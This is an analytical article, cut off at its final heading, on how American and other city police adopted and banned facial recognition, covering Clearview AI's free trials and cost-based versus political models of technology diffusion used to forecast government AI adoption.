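# City adoption and bans of facial recognition as evidence for forecasting how governments adopt AI

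## Facial recognition in city policing and the records that exist of it

Facial recognition software compares images of faces to check or discover who a person is. Researchers began work on it in the 1960s. American public agencies started using it in the 1990s, when motor vehicle offices in West Virginia and New Mexico searched their photographs for people who held several licenses under different names. In 1999 Minnesota built it into a statewide mug shot system. City police forces in many countries have adopted it since the 2000s. In 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own agencies from using it. Other cities passed similar bans, and a few later reversed them.

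Governments have used facial recognition for longer than most AI capabilities, so forecasters use it to estimate how fast governments will adopt others. A common expectation is that agencies adopt a technology once it is cheap enough to be worth having. The rival view is that elections, councils and courts set the pace. Deciding between them requires knowing which agencies had facial recognition, since when, and with whose permission. The records that might show this are incomplete, and no two measure the same thing.

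### From a face to a list of candidates

*Facial Recognition Report* (Geraghty 2021), a National League of Cities guide for city officials, describes four steps in how the software works. The software finds a face in the image, adjusts the image so that the face is in a standard position, turns the features of the face into a code, and compares that code with the codes of other faces. The code is a long list of numbers, called a template or an embedding. It is produced by a neural network trained on many photographs to give similar lists for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people.

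Comparing two templates yields a similarity score, and each vendor uses its own scale. In *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which benchmarks these algorithms, gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One company's 2024 algorithm gave the pair a score of 6,803.72, and another company's 2025 algorithm gave it 0.4118. Both scores indicated a strong match, one that photographs of two different people would produce less than once in two million comparisons. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the same pair. A score can therefore be interpreted only against a threshold, which the system's owner chooses. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but also misses some true ones.

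A one-to-one check, such as unlocking a phone or passing an airport gate, compares a face with the single stored image of the person someone claims to be and returns yes or no. A one-to-many search compares a face with a whole collection of images, called the gallery, and ranks the results. Grother shows a search that returns eight candidates with scores of 3.142, 2.998, 1.626 and so on down to 0.016. One agency may have an examiner look at all eight, while another may set a threshold of 3.0, so its examiner sees only the top candidate. Without a threshold, the software fills the list whether or not the person being searched for is in the gallery, so a candidate is only a lead to follow up.

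The best current algorithms are very good at finding a person in a large gallery of photographs. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery of 12 million other people, and recent algorithms ranked it first when he searched with a photograph of his face in full profile. They can still fail when the image is very poor, the stored photograph is old, or the person has a twin. Faces only 32 by 24 pixels can also produce high scores for the wrong person.

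Police search galleries in two ways. Retrospective search compares a still image, such as a frame from a shop camera, with a stored collection of faces after the event. Live facial recognition scans the faces of passers-by in real time against a list of wanted people. Live use needs a similarity threshold, since no examiner could review eight candidates for everyone on a busy street. It also involves many more comparisons. If 10,000 people walk past a camera that checks them against a list of 1,000 people, the software makes ten million comparisons, and a false match rate of one in a million gives about ten false alerts.

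The choice of gallery matters more in a retrospective search. According to Geraghty, in 2021 New York City and Detroit searched only mug shots, while Lincoln, Nebraska, also searched driver's license photographs, which at least 26 states allowed.

### How a city comes to have it

An agency has adopted a system when it uses the system continuously and with official approval. A trial does not count as adoption, and neither does one officer's use of an app on their own initiative. This distinction is hard to apply because a police department can get face searches in several ways, some of which leave almost no written records.

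The simplest way for a city to get facial recognition is to buy the software. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities about how such purchases happen. Some of the cities required the city council to approve every contract, and others did not. Some required a review by the information technology department, but in at least one city the police could skip it. In some cities, staff could make purchases below a dollar limit at their own discretion, and the limit varied by city. At least one other city sent every deal with a vendor, even a donation, through a central review. Without such a review, free subscriptions and donated tools could also fall under the limit. The paper cites the data company Palantir, which donated predictive policing software to New Orleans. The free trials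 that the company Clearview AI gave American police officers could fall under the limit in the same way. A city can also join a contract that another government has already negotiated, often without renegotiating the terms. A council can therefore stop a purchase only if local rules require the purchase to come before it.

Some cities have changed those rules. Governing's *How Should Government Regulate Emerging Technology?* describes the process in Somerville, Massachusetts, where police who want any surveillance technology must explain it to the council in writing, and the council votes after public meetings. Besides Oakland and Berkeley, close to a dozen American cities had ordinances of this type by 2019, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

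Many police departments have no facial recognition system of their own and rely on one run by a state or county. New York and Detroit have their own software and operators, but far more local agencies send photographs to state agencies, the FBI or fusion centers, which are offices where several levels of government share intelligence. In New Orleans, the state's fusion center runs the searches for the city police. A city council can at most bar its own police from requesting searches, while the body that runs the system or the state legislature can end the service for every city at once. Biometric Update's *The tide on face biometric bans is turning and keeps turning* reports that California's 2019 law on police cameras shut down TACIDS, a regional system that let local officers run face searches.

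An officer can also ask a colleague at another agency to run a search. Police in Austin, Texas, received search results by email from outside the department, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do*. San Francisco police once sent other agencies a bulletin with a photograph of an unknown suspect, and when one of those agencies ran a search unprompted, San Francisco used the result. Nobody approves these exchanges in advance. A ban prevents them only if it covers search results as well as the software. Berkeley's does, but EFF found in 2022 that five of the 17 local bans it reviewed let police investigating a specific crime use results that someone else had obtained.

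A city may also get face matching through a camera contract. If it already has body cameras or a video network, it needs only the software, and the council that approved the cameras may never have voted on face matching. Sometimes a city gets the whole network free. In 2017 the Chinese company Huawei gave the French town of Valenciennes a surveillance system with high-definition cameras and a command center. In the United States, state legislatures have restricted this route more than city councils have. Oregon and New Hampshire forbid police to run facial recognition on body camera footage (ASIS International, *Facial Recognition in the United States*), and California did so for three years.

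A city council may lack the authority to ban police use of facial recognition. The trade editor Larry Anderson pointed out in 2021 that Baltimore's council could not do so because the state of Maryland controlled the city's police. A council may also not know that its police use the technology. In Norfolk, Virginia, the mayor and most councilors were unaware that the police were using it.

### What the records hold

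Only one source can be used to estimate the share of American police departments that use facial recognition, a survey by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the statistical office of the US Justice Department. Every few years the bureau sends a long questionnaire on staffing, policy and equipment to a sample of state and local agencies, and each row of the data holds one agency's answers about itself at one date. The survey misses any agency that adopted a system and dropped it between two surveys. The answers also depend on what the person filling in the form knows. Johnson and colleagues found that some city technology officials learned of cheap purchases only after coworkers had made them. A department that relies on a state fusion center for facial recognition could reasonably answer either yes or no when asked whether it uses the technology.

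Fight for the Future (2019), a digital rights group that wants facial recognition banned, launched a map of its use in July 2019. The group built the map from public reports and tips, and acknowledged that secrecy made a complete list nearly impossible. In April 2021 it added nearly 2,000 agencies that had used Clearview AI's app "in some fashion", according to data from a confidential source (Fight for the Future 2021). An entry on the map can therefore represent either a standing contract or one officer's trial. Plotting the entries by the date they appeared would show a surge in spring 2021 that came from adding one leaked dataset, not from a surge in adoption.

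Lists of laws have one row per ordinance or statute. EFF, a campaign group, keeps one such list, and the Security Industry Association, the trade group for makers of security equipment, publishes another for its members. Neither list shows whether police obey the laws. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 bans, and police told its reporters that they could still use the technology.

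The main record for China is a procurement database that the Ministry of Finance maintains. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) extracted 2,997,105 contracts from it, covering 2013 to 2019, for *AI-tocracy*, a study of political unrest and police purchasing. Each row is one contract and lists the good or service, the date, the value, the winning bid and sometimes the losing bids. In one contract from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a face recognition system to cover at least 30 million people. The economists identified such contracts by matching suppliers against a list of 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms, which left 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies. Because they matched on the supplier, the count can include contracts with listed firms for other products, and it misses facial recognition bought from general contractors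 not on the list. The main analysis also leaves out provincial purchases, which make up almost 40 percent of the public security contracts in Xinjiang.

Some purchases never reach the database, and others are later removed. Chinese law requires agencies to publish their bids, but The New York Times' *China's expanding surveillance state* (2022) found the documents scattered over obscure web pages that officials often take down. The magazine ChinaFile gathered some 76,000 notices of surveillance purchases from 2004 to May 2020, according to its *Key Takeaways*. One purchase can generate several notices, such as an announcement, an amendment and an award. In a smaller ChinaFile collection on the monitoring of public opinion, from the same government website, only 1,271 of 3,108 notices were labeled as awards. ChinaFile's *Methodology* adds that some provinces post notices diligently and others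 do not, so a difference between two provinces' counts may only reflect differences in posting.

The widest record is an index from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. For *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, Feldstein (2019) searched news reports, company documents and academic work on 176 countries, with one full-time researcher and some volunteers. The index shows whether any source documents AI surveillance in each country, of which types and from which companies, but not how widely it is used or when use began. A country with cameras in a single city is therefore counted the same as China. On this measure, 51 percent of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies. IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, objected in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that usage in China is far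 higher than in Western democracies. That is a fair objection to reading the percentages as amounts of use. Feldstein had avoided scoring countries by degree because the evidence was so thin that the scores would mostly reflect the researcher's own bias.

The index does not work well as a time series either. It listed facial recognition in 64 of 176 countries in 2019, and *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) lists it in 78 of 179. Some of the 14 additional countries may have bought systems in between, but others may already have had them in 2019, before journalists reported on them.

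All these records, including the Bureau's survey, rest on what agencies or their observers report. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) similarly separates governments' stated adoption of chatbots, which procurement files and inventories record, from what officials routinely do with them.

### Seventeen, twenty-one or twenty-three

Published totals of local restrictions on facial recognition in the United States disagree, even though there are only a couple of dozen and councils pass the ordinances in public. The industry's figures come from the Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) and from earlier reports of that group's counts.

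| Source and date | Local total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EFF, 2022 | 17 | Bans on use by local government |
| Governing, March 2023 | 21, plus the state of Vermont | Bans on police use passed "at some point", from Fight for the Future |
| Biometric Update, May 2024 | 21, plus the state of Vermont | Bans on police use, from the Security Industry Association |
| Security Industry Association, December 2025 | 23, plus 13 states | Laws that specifically address facial recognition |

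The rise from 17 to 21 almost certainly reflects different definitions rather than new bans. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* lists roughly 18 city bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021 and none in 2022 or 2023. A city that forbade only its police to use the technology belongs in a count of police bans but may not belong in EFF's. Governing's figure also includes cities that no longer have bans. New Orleans, one of EFF's 17, eased its rules later in 2022 but still counts as having passed a ban. The industry's figure of 23 includes laws that only set conditions on use as well as bans. That total had not changed since December 2024, when Security Systems News' *SIA releases updated Guide to State & Local Laws on Facial Recognition* (2024) gave the same figure.

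Baltimore could be included in or left out of a count of city bans, depending on the definition. Its 2021 ordinance barred residents, businesses and most of the city government from using face surveillance until December 2022, but exempted the police (Lazzarotti, Gavejian and Atrakchi, 2021, *Baltimore Officially Bans Private Use of Facial Recognition Technology*). The ordinance was a moratorium, meaning a prohibition that expires on a set day or once some condition is met, although headlines called it a ban. The difference matters for forecasting because a moratorium lapses if legislators do nothing, while a ban has no end date and stays in force until they vote to repeal it.

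With so few cases, the reversal rate depends on which list of laws is used. Three reversals would be 18 percent of 17 laws but 13 percent of 23, and the gap widens if some of the 23 never prohibited anything. Calculating a usable rate requires a list of named ordinances, with the date each took effect, the date it ended if it did, and the agencies it bound.

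## Cost-driven models of diffusion and the political and legal alternatives

To forecast from a list of dated adoptions, bans and repeals, a forecaster needs a theory of what produced the dates. Economists, marketing researchers, sociologists and political scientists have theories of diffusion, the spread of a technology or policy through a population of possible adopters over time. Young (2006), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, compares five such theories, in which people adopt late because of inertia, because they have not heard of the innovation, because too few others have it, because they have not seen enough good results, or because it still costs too much. Several of these theories produce the same S-shaped curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. An S-shaped curve in the number of police departments with facial recognition would therefore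 be weak evidence of why they adopted it.

### Adoption when the benefit exceeds the cost

In the threshold model, each agency adopts once the benefit to it exceeds the cost, so more agencies adopt as the cost falls. (Sociologists use "threshold" differently, to mean the number of other people who must act before a person joins in.) Agencies adopt at different times because they gain different amounts. A large city with thousands of robberies on camera gets more out of face searches than a small town does, so it will buy at a price the town would refuse.

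Suppose that a system costs every city c dollars a year and that a city's annual benefit from it is B dollars. A few cities gain far more than the rest, so a reasonable choice for B is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of B follows the bell-shaped normal curve. Let m be the median benefit and s the spread, meaning the standard deviation of ln B. A city adopts if B > c, which is the same as ln B > ln c. Subtracting ln m and dividing by s turns ln B into a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The share of cities that adopt is then the chance that such a variable exceeds (ln c − ln m)/s. Because the normal curve is symmetric, this equals

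share adopting = Φ((ln m − ln c) / s)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

In an invented example where m = $10,000 and s = 1.5, a city one standard deviation above the median gains about $45,000 a year, and a city one standard deviation below it gains about $2,200.

| Annual cost | Share of cities whose benefit exceeds the cost | Share adopting if only 60% of cities would approve a purchase |
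|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 6% | 4% |
| $25,000 | 27% | 16% |
| $4,000 | 73% | 44% |
| $100 | over 99% | 60% |

The last column assumes that 40 percent of cities would refuse the purchase at any price, and that those cities have the same spread of benefits as the others.

A forecaster with only early data could easily miss the refusals. Suppose the last column is the truth, and the forecaster fits the plain threshold model to adoption at the two highest prices. The model fits those two points perfectly, with m at about $4,500 and s at about 1.74. But it predicts 53 percent adoption at $4,000, when the true figure is 44 percent, and 99 percent at $100, when the true figure is 60 percent. At high prices, political refusal looks the same as low benefit in the adoption data. The gap between the forecast and the truth widens as the price approaches zero, which is why the free trials that Clearview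 AI gave American police are such useful evidence.

Cost enters the formula as a logarithm, so each halving of the price moves adoption the same distance along the normal curve. If the price falls by a steady percentage every year, adoption follows an S-shaped curve. Its steepness depends only on the rate of the price fall divided by s, so a fast fall among very different cities gives the same curve as a slow fall among similar ones. In Young's more general form, the share of adopters at time t is F(θ(t)), where θ is some outside quantity that only rises, such as the total fall in price so far, and F is the distribution of thresholds. Many pairs of F and θ produce the same rising curve, so the model can't be used to predict adoption until somebody measures at least one of them separately. For facial recognition, contracts give some of the prices, but no comparable record exists of what a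 face search is worth to a police department.

"Cost" also needs a fixed definition before the model can be tested. If it includes conflict with the city council, every refusal to adopt counts as a high cost and no evidence could contradict the model. A fair test limits cost to money and staff time, including cameras, storage, training and the examiners who check possible matches.

A buyer who expects the price to keep falling may wait even when the system would already pay for itself. Karshenas and Stoneman, in *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects*, therefore include a second condition for adoption, that waiting must not be more profitable than buying now. Suppose a city can buy a system outright for $25,000, expects the price to be $15,000 next year, and pays 5 percent interest. Buying now costs an extra $10,000 plus $1,250 in interest, so it makes sense only if a year's use is worth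 more than $11,250. A rapid fall in price can therefore delay purchases, and a slowdown in the fall can trigger them.

### An application to computer vision

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, applied the threshold rule to computer vision, the branch of AI that includes facial recognition. They identified 414 tasks in American non-farm businesses that computer vision might do, such as inspecting goods for damage. They surveyed people familiar with the work about how accurate a replacement would have to be, and estimated what a system that accurate would cost to build and run for five years. Under the rule, a firm automates a task if the system costs less than paying workers to do it over the same period.

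The study's example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients makes up about 6 percent of their work. Automating the checks would save the bakery around $14,000 a year, or about $64,000 over five years at the study's discount rate of 5 percent. The engineering alone would cost about $2.9 million over the same period, based on an assumed $1.765 million to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it.

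Across the economy, firms would find it worthwhile to automate tasks accounting for only 23 percent of the pay for vision work. The share would be 49 percent with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, and 88 percent if one system could do each task for the whole economy. Costs have to fall exponentially for the share to grow linearly. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that if costs halved every year from 2022, half of the vision work would be worth automating by 2026, but if they fell 10 percent a year, less than half would be by 2042. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), which counts only the part of each task that depends on sight, estimates the share for single firms at about 11 percent.

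These percentages are of limited use for police departments. Svanberg and colleagues excluded public administration, and they measured the benefit as wages saved. Before facial recognition, nobody on a police payroll compared shop camera images with millions of mug shots, so the software mostly adds a new ability and saves few wages. The gap between 23 and 88 percent is more relevant, because a facial recognition company builds one system and spreads the cost over many customers. Even a small department may therefore find the price worth paying. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that vendors could reach most firms this way quickly, partly because selling is slow. They cited closing rates as low as 20 percent in business technology sales.

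They checked their measures against unemployment risk by occupation from 2010 to 2020 and found that the measures accounted for 10.9 percent of the variation, slightly more than earlier measures of automation did. This check does not test whether the organizations that stood to gain bought systems, or when.

### Adoption by contagion

Price does not appear at all in the standard model from marketing, which Frank Bass published in 1969. It treats a new product like an infection:

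dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of agencies that have adopted, and 1 − F is the share that have not. The term p + qF is the hazard rate, the chance that an agency which has not yet adopted does so in the next short period. It has a constant part, p, for influences from outside such as advertising, and a part that grows with the number of previous adopters, qF, for word of mouth. Starting from zero adopters, the solution is

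F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) e^(−(p+q)t))

With invented values of p = 0.02 and q = 0.4 a year, 25 percent of agencies have adopted after five years and 76 percent after ten. Adoption is fastest in the eighth year.

In this model the hazard rate divided by the share of adopters, F, is q + p/F, which falls as F grows. Young proved that the ratio still falls no matter how p and q vary across agencies. If the ratio rose in the data, then, contagion could not be the only cause. Checking this requires more frequent counts of adopters than the Bureau of Justice Statistics survey provides.

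Cost and contagion can operate together. Karshenas and Stoneman included both in one hazard model of the spread of computer-controlled machine tools among British engineering firms. They found strong evidence that firms differed in how much they gained from adopting and that they learned from earlier adopters, but little evidence that a firm's gain shrank as its competitors adopted or that firms raced to be early. Police departments do not compete for customers, so these competitive effects are probably even weaker among them.

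Neither model as written allows an agency to stop using a system. In the Bass equation, p, q and 1 − F are never negative, so F can only rise until every agency has adopted. The threshold model assumes that adoption is permanent and that the cost only falls. The threshold formula could be read in reverse, so that agencies drop the system if its cost rises back above the benefit, but it still wouldn't account for a council that bans a cheap and useful system.

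A modeler can add a term for quitting to the Bass equation, which becomes dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F) − rF, where r is the rate at which adopters drop out. With r = 0.1 and the other values unchanged, adoption levels off at about 77 percent instead of 100 percent. The new term doesn't include the reasons agencies quit, though, and an election or a court ruling could change r suddenly.

### Adoption as a political event

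Political scientists usually start from the chance that a government acts in a given year, and ask what raises or lowers it. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, used this approach, event history analysis, to study why American states created lotteries. Their data have one row per state per year, for 48 states from 1964, when New Hampshire started the first lottery in their data, to 1986. A state stays in the data, as part of the "risk set", until the year it adopts a lottery, and then leaves. The hazard rate is the chance that a state still in the risk set adopts that year. They modeled it as

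hazard = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x's were the timing of elections for governor, the number of neighboring states with a lottery, income per person, the state budget balance, the share of the population who were religious fundamentalists, and whether one party controlled the governorship and both houses of the legislature. The b's were weights estimated from the data.

States were more likely to adopt a lottery when neighboring states had one and in election years. The published weights imply that a state with a 3 percent chance of adopting in a given year would have about a 5 percent chance with one more lottery next door, and 9 percent with two more. A state with a 1 percent chance in the year after an election would have a chance of nearly 7 percent in an election year. Lotteries are popular, so politicians had reason to create them just before elections. Berry and Berry expected the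 opposite timing for unpopular measures such as new taxes. Elections could therefore speed up or delay the adoption of facial recognition, depending on what local voters think of it.

The state budget was the model's closest measure of an economic motive, since a state short of money should want a lottery most. Its estimated effect had the expected sign but was not statistically significant. Lutter's *The adoption of lotteries in the United States, 1964* extended the period to 2007 and found that budgets mattered, along with politics, competition between neighboring states and the social acceptance of gambling. When events are rare, a few more years of data can change which causes appear to matter.

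Facial recognition calls for three analyses of this kind, covering adoption of the technology by agencies without it, passage of bans by cities without one, and reversal of existing bans through repeal, expiry or substantial loosening. Berry and Berry dropped each state from their data once it had a lottery, so their study cannot show why governments reverse a policy. Volden (2016), in *Failures*, studied reversals of welfare-to-work policies in the 50 states from 1997 to 2002. He compared states in pairs. If both had a policy and it failed in one of them, for instance because few welfare recipients found jobs, the other became much more likely to abandon it. The effect was stronger when the two states had similar ideologies and when the second state had a more professional legislature. If the same holds for facial recognition bans, a city would be more likely to repeal its ban after its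 officials see one go badly in a politically similar city.

An event history model can also include price as a predictor, which in principle allows a direct comparison of the effects of cost and politics. But if every agency faces the same price in a given year, the model can't separate the effect of a price cut from the effect of anything else that changed nationally that year, such as better algorithms or a wave of protests. The comparison works only if some agencies face lower prices than others at the same time, because of a grant, a free trial or free access to a state system.

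The small number of cases is another limit. Berry and Berry had only about 26 adoptions to analyze, spread over 857 state-years. American cities have passed fewer facial recognition laws than that and have reversed only a few.

### Learning, competition, imitation and coercion

Evidence that governments follow their neighbors does not explain why they do. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) tried to separate four reasons, using the antismoking laws of the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. These laws covered smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes.

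Learning means that officials adopt a policy because they saw it succeed elsewhere. Shipan and Volden could not observe success city by city, so they measured the opportunity to learn, using the share of a state's population living in cities that already had the law. Competition concerns the money a city might lose to its neighbors, for example when restaurant customers drive to the next town to smoke. They measured this as the population of nearby cities without the law, divided by the city's own population. If neither has a law, a town beside a city five times its size scores 5.0, and the city scores 0.2.

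Imitation occurs when officials copy a city they admire, regardless of the policy's results. A city was open to imitation if the nearest larger city in its state had already passed the law. Coercion occurs when a state passes its own law or pre-empts local ones by forbidding cities to legislate on the subject.

Shipan and Volden found evidence of all four mechanisms. Imitation faded quickly, while learning and competition lasted longer. Larger cities learned more from others, worried less about losing business and imitated less. Shipan and Volden acknowledge that their measures overlap. When a large neighboring city passes a law, officials can learn from it, imitate it and worry less about losing business to that city. Cities in the same state may also pass similar laws because their voters are alike, so the study controlled for each city's characteristics.

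State law can directly set the timing of local decisions. Shipan and Volden cite North Carolina, which barred stricter local smoking rules but gave localities three months to pass their own first. Localities adopted 89 new regulations in those three months, compared with 16 in all the years before. Models based on cost or contagion would not have predicted a rush in those months.

A police department would be learning if it bought face search software after a neighboring department solved cases with it, and imitating if it bought the software because a big-city department had it. Competition fits police technology less well, though officials might fear that thieves will favor towns without cameras. Bans can spread through the same mechanisms as the technology, and at the same time. *Transnational diffusion*, a review of how policies spread between countries, uses the same four mechanisms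 but calls imitation "emulation."

### Veto points

A veto point is a body that can stop a purchase or its use, such as a council, court, regulator or legislature. The simplest way to add veto points to the threshold model is to multiply the share of cities that would benefit by the share that could get approval, as in the last column of the invented example. If a purchase needs three separate approvals and each body grants 84 percent of requests, about 60 percent of purchases go through, and adoption cannot rise above that share however cheap the system becomes.

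Requiring a council to approve contracts in advance lowers the number of adopters. A court or regulator usually acts later, after someone sues or complains, so the police may use a system for years before losing it. If police can buy freely, opponents need a majority to stop them, but if the council must approve surveillance technology first, as in Somerville, Massachusetts, supporters need a majority to begin. Two councils with the same mix of opinions could therefore end up with different results. Veto points also protect bans, since a repeal has to get past the same bodies.

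The evidence from lotteries suggests that predicting adoption requires knowing what the members of the bodies that can block a decision want and what else they could agree on, as well as how many such bodies there are. Berry and Berry found that states under one party's control adopted lotteries less readily, although they had expected the opposite because there was no second party to block the bill. They suggested that unified governments could push through large tax increases, while divided ones settled for a lottery because it was less controversial.

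Even where nobody can block a purchase, the police may not weigh benefit against cost. Hill and O'Connor (2024), in *Towards a Macro-Level Theoretical Understanding of Police Services' Acquisition of Risk Technologies*, review research on how North American police departments choose technology, including studies that found the choices unconnected to the departments' strategies and goals. They discuss the garbage can model, in which an organization accumulates problems and solutions and matches them more or less by chance. A department may acquire software because an officer accepted a free trial, and only then look for uses for it.

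They also point out that some vendors have offered police discounts in return for testimonials and referrals to other agencies. Under that arrangement the price depends on who has already bought, so a test that treats price as an external factor would attribute to cost some of the effect of vendors' marketing. But a purchase that looks irrational can still fit the threshold model. Hill and O'Connor cite a finding that poorly performing police services may adopt riskier technologies earlier, possibly because they have more to gain.

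### What each explanation predicts

More than one of these explanations may hold in the same city. They differ most on what happens when the price is close to zero and on how a reversal or a cancellation happens. A cancellation is an agency's decision to stop using a system it had adopted, with or without a ban.

| Explanation | Timing | Similar cities | Near-zero price | Reversals and cancellations |
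|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling cost (threshold model) | Adoption follows the price down, with the cities that gain most going first | Adopt at about the same price | Almost every city adopts | Agencies cancel only if the cost rises or the benefit falls; the model has no bans to reverse |
| Contagion (Bass model) | An S-shaped curve that depends on how many agencies already have the system | Differ only by chance or in their contacts | No effect, as price is not in the model | None |
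| Learning, competition and imitation | Cities act after neighbors or larger cities do, soon after if they are imitating | Differ if their neighbors differ | Adds early adopters for others to copy | Spread between politically similar cities after visible failures |
| Elections and public opinion | Decisions cluster around elections, before or after depending on popularity | Differ if voters or officeholders differ | Cities with hostile officials still refuse | Follow a change of officeholders or of public opinion |
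| Veto points and state law | Sudden changes when a council, court or legislature acts | Differ if only one of them needs approval, or if they are in different states | Adoption stops at the share of cities that can get approval | Cancellations follow rulings and votes; bans last until a repeal passes or an end date arrives |
| Vendor-led buying (garbage can model) | Adoption follows sales campaigns and trial offers | Differ haphazardly | Many agencies try the system and fewer keep it | Quiet cancellations without a vote, as trials end or interested officers leave |

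## Clearview AI's free trials and the early spread among American police

In the threshold model, nearly every police department adopts facial recognition once it costs almost nothing. In 2019 the New York company Clearview AI made its face search app free for individual officers by offering trials to almost anyone with a police email address. Some departments could search faces before that.

### Face searches before the free app

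The Perpetual Line-Up, a 2016 study from Georgetown University's law school, confirmed 52 state and local agencies that were using or had used facial recognition. It estimated that about half of Americans lived in the jurisdiction of a police force with access to the technology. So few agencies could cover so many people because one state system can serve hundreds of towns. Sixteen states also let the FBI search their driver's license photos, which covered close to 64 million people.

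The transparency groups Open the Government and MuckRock sent 100 public records requests. Fast Company reported their early finding that most departments had not bought a facial recognition system and got face searches through data sharing.

Estimates of the share of departments with facial recognition range from a tenth to a quarter. The Bureau of Justice Statistics collected data on it in 2016. *Police Facial Recognition Technology Can’t Tell Black People Apart*, a Scientific American article by criminologists who analyzed those data for 1,136 cities, later put the share of state and local forces that regularly access such systems at more than a quarter. The Georgetown researchers had also estimated about one in four, but their count included agencies that only had the option of searching another agency's system.

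Oliver and Kugler, in *Surveying Surveillance*, got a much lower figure. In June and July 2020 they invited the police chiefs of 7,339 local governments with more than 1,000 residents to take a survey, and 434 (5.9 percent) responded. Only 9.7 percent of those chiefs said their department used facial recognition or had access to it. Most of these departments used it rarely, and none had live facial recognition. Because the response rate was so low, the departments that answered may differ from those that did not. Chiefs also could not report searches they did not know about.

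The share of departments with facial recognition varied little with town size, from 7.4 percent in places with fewer than 2,600 residents to 10.6 percent in places with more than 10,000. The share with license plate readers rose from 7.4 percent to 36 percent, as the threshold model would predict. Facial recognition probably rose less because small departments can use other agencies' systems without buying anything. Only six departments named their supplier, and four of them named a shared government system: Pennsylvania's justice network (twice), a consortium based in Oakland County, Michigan, and the Pinellas County sheriff's system in Florida.

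Oliver and Kugler also asked departments without facial recognition why they didn't have it, allowing more than one reason. Of the 369 that gave any, 55.6 percent chose "too expensive", 49.6 percent had never seriously considered it, 20.3 percent cited privacy concerns and 16.3 percent cited a lack of political support. They concluded that cost was a bigger barrier than politics. That may be right, but the chiefs' answers may not have reflected actual prices. Only 33.1 percent gave cost as a reason for not having a cell-site simulator, a device that imitates a phone tower and can cost $148,000 or more, while by the summer of 2020 some police departments were paying $1,000 or $2,000 for a license to search faces.

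### How accuracy and price changed

Accuracy improved before the price fell. In tests that NIST published in 2018, the best algorithm failed to find the right person in 0.2 percent of searches, compared with 4 percent in 2014 and 5 percent in 2010. Most of the photographs in those tests were much better than those from a shop camera. Kinsey, in *Written Statement of K Kinsey USCCR*, told the US Commission on Civil Rights that nobody had publicly tested the systems police use or the photographs they search.

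During the free trials, NIST had not yet tested Clearview's accuracy. The company advertised figures from 98.6 to 100 percent, all from tests by people connected to it. It first submitted its algorithm to NIST in October 2021 and ranked in the top 10 of about 300. That ranking was for one-to-one checks, which compare two photos, and not for searching a gallery.

The price of facial recognition fell all at once, because Clearview reportedly charged about a tenth of what competitors did. BuzzFeed News found what several early customers had paid, and the per-license prices can be compared with that of a 2026 federal contract.

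| Buyer | Payment | Cost per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| Wyomissing, Pennsylvania, police | $1,000 for one license | $1,000, if the license ran for a year |
| Atlanta police, 2019 | $6,000 for three licenses | $2,000 |
| Chicago police, to the end of 2021 | $49,875 for 30 users for two years | $831 |
| US Customs and Border Protection, 2026 | $225,000 for 15 licenses for one year | $15,000 |

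The federal contract may include services that the police licenses did not, so the last row doesn't prove that Clearview raised its price for police. It is still a reason not to assume that the price kept falling after 2020.

The low price also depended on Clearview taking a legal risk. It filled its gallery with more than three billion photographs copied without permission from Facebook, Instagram and other websites, which no other company had been willing to do. Police departments that bought the app got a gallery far larger than any mug shot collection, without having to build or maintain it. If courts had stopped the copying early on, the cheap product would not have existed, no matter how much the cost of computing fell.

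### A free trial for any officer

Clearview offered free trials to individual police officers so that they would press their departments to buy the app, as companies such as Slack and Dropbox do with employees. Most trials lasted 30 days and allowed unlimited searches. The company wrote to police in Lakeland, Florida, in November 2019 that the offer had "no strings attached" and that the app took a minute to install. It told officers to "run wild", to try the app on friends and family, and to invite colleagues. Police also heard about the app from each other. A crime analyst in Leawood, Kansas, signed up on a peer's recommendation and then found that a detective in the same department already had an account.

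From the summer of 2019 to February 2020, officers needed no permission to sign up for Clearview. The company began requiring a supervisor's approval, and an administrator to monitor use, only after March 2020. A year later, it began requiring officers to enter a case number before searching.

Officers could therefore use Clearview without paying and without asking anyone who might have refused the purchase. In Raleigh, North Carolina, the police department had been a paying customer, but it dropped Clearview when it could not get the company to comply fully with an audit, and put a moratorium on the app in February 2020. Some of its officers then signed up for free trials. In Alameda, California, an officer had warned the company of "an uphill battle" to get a paid contract approved. The council banned facial recognition in December 2019, but police kept using the app until at least February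 2020. Price alone can't explain the high use during the trials, since officers in both cities were getting around a decision against using the app.

### The leaked search logs

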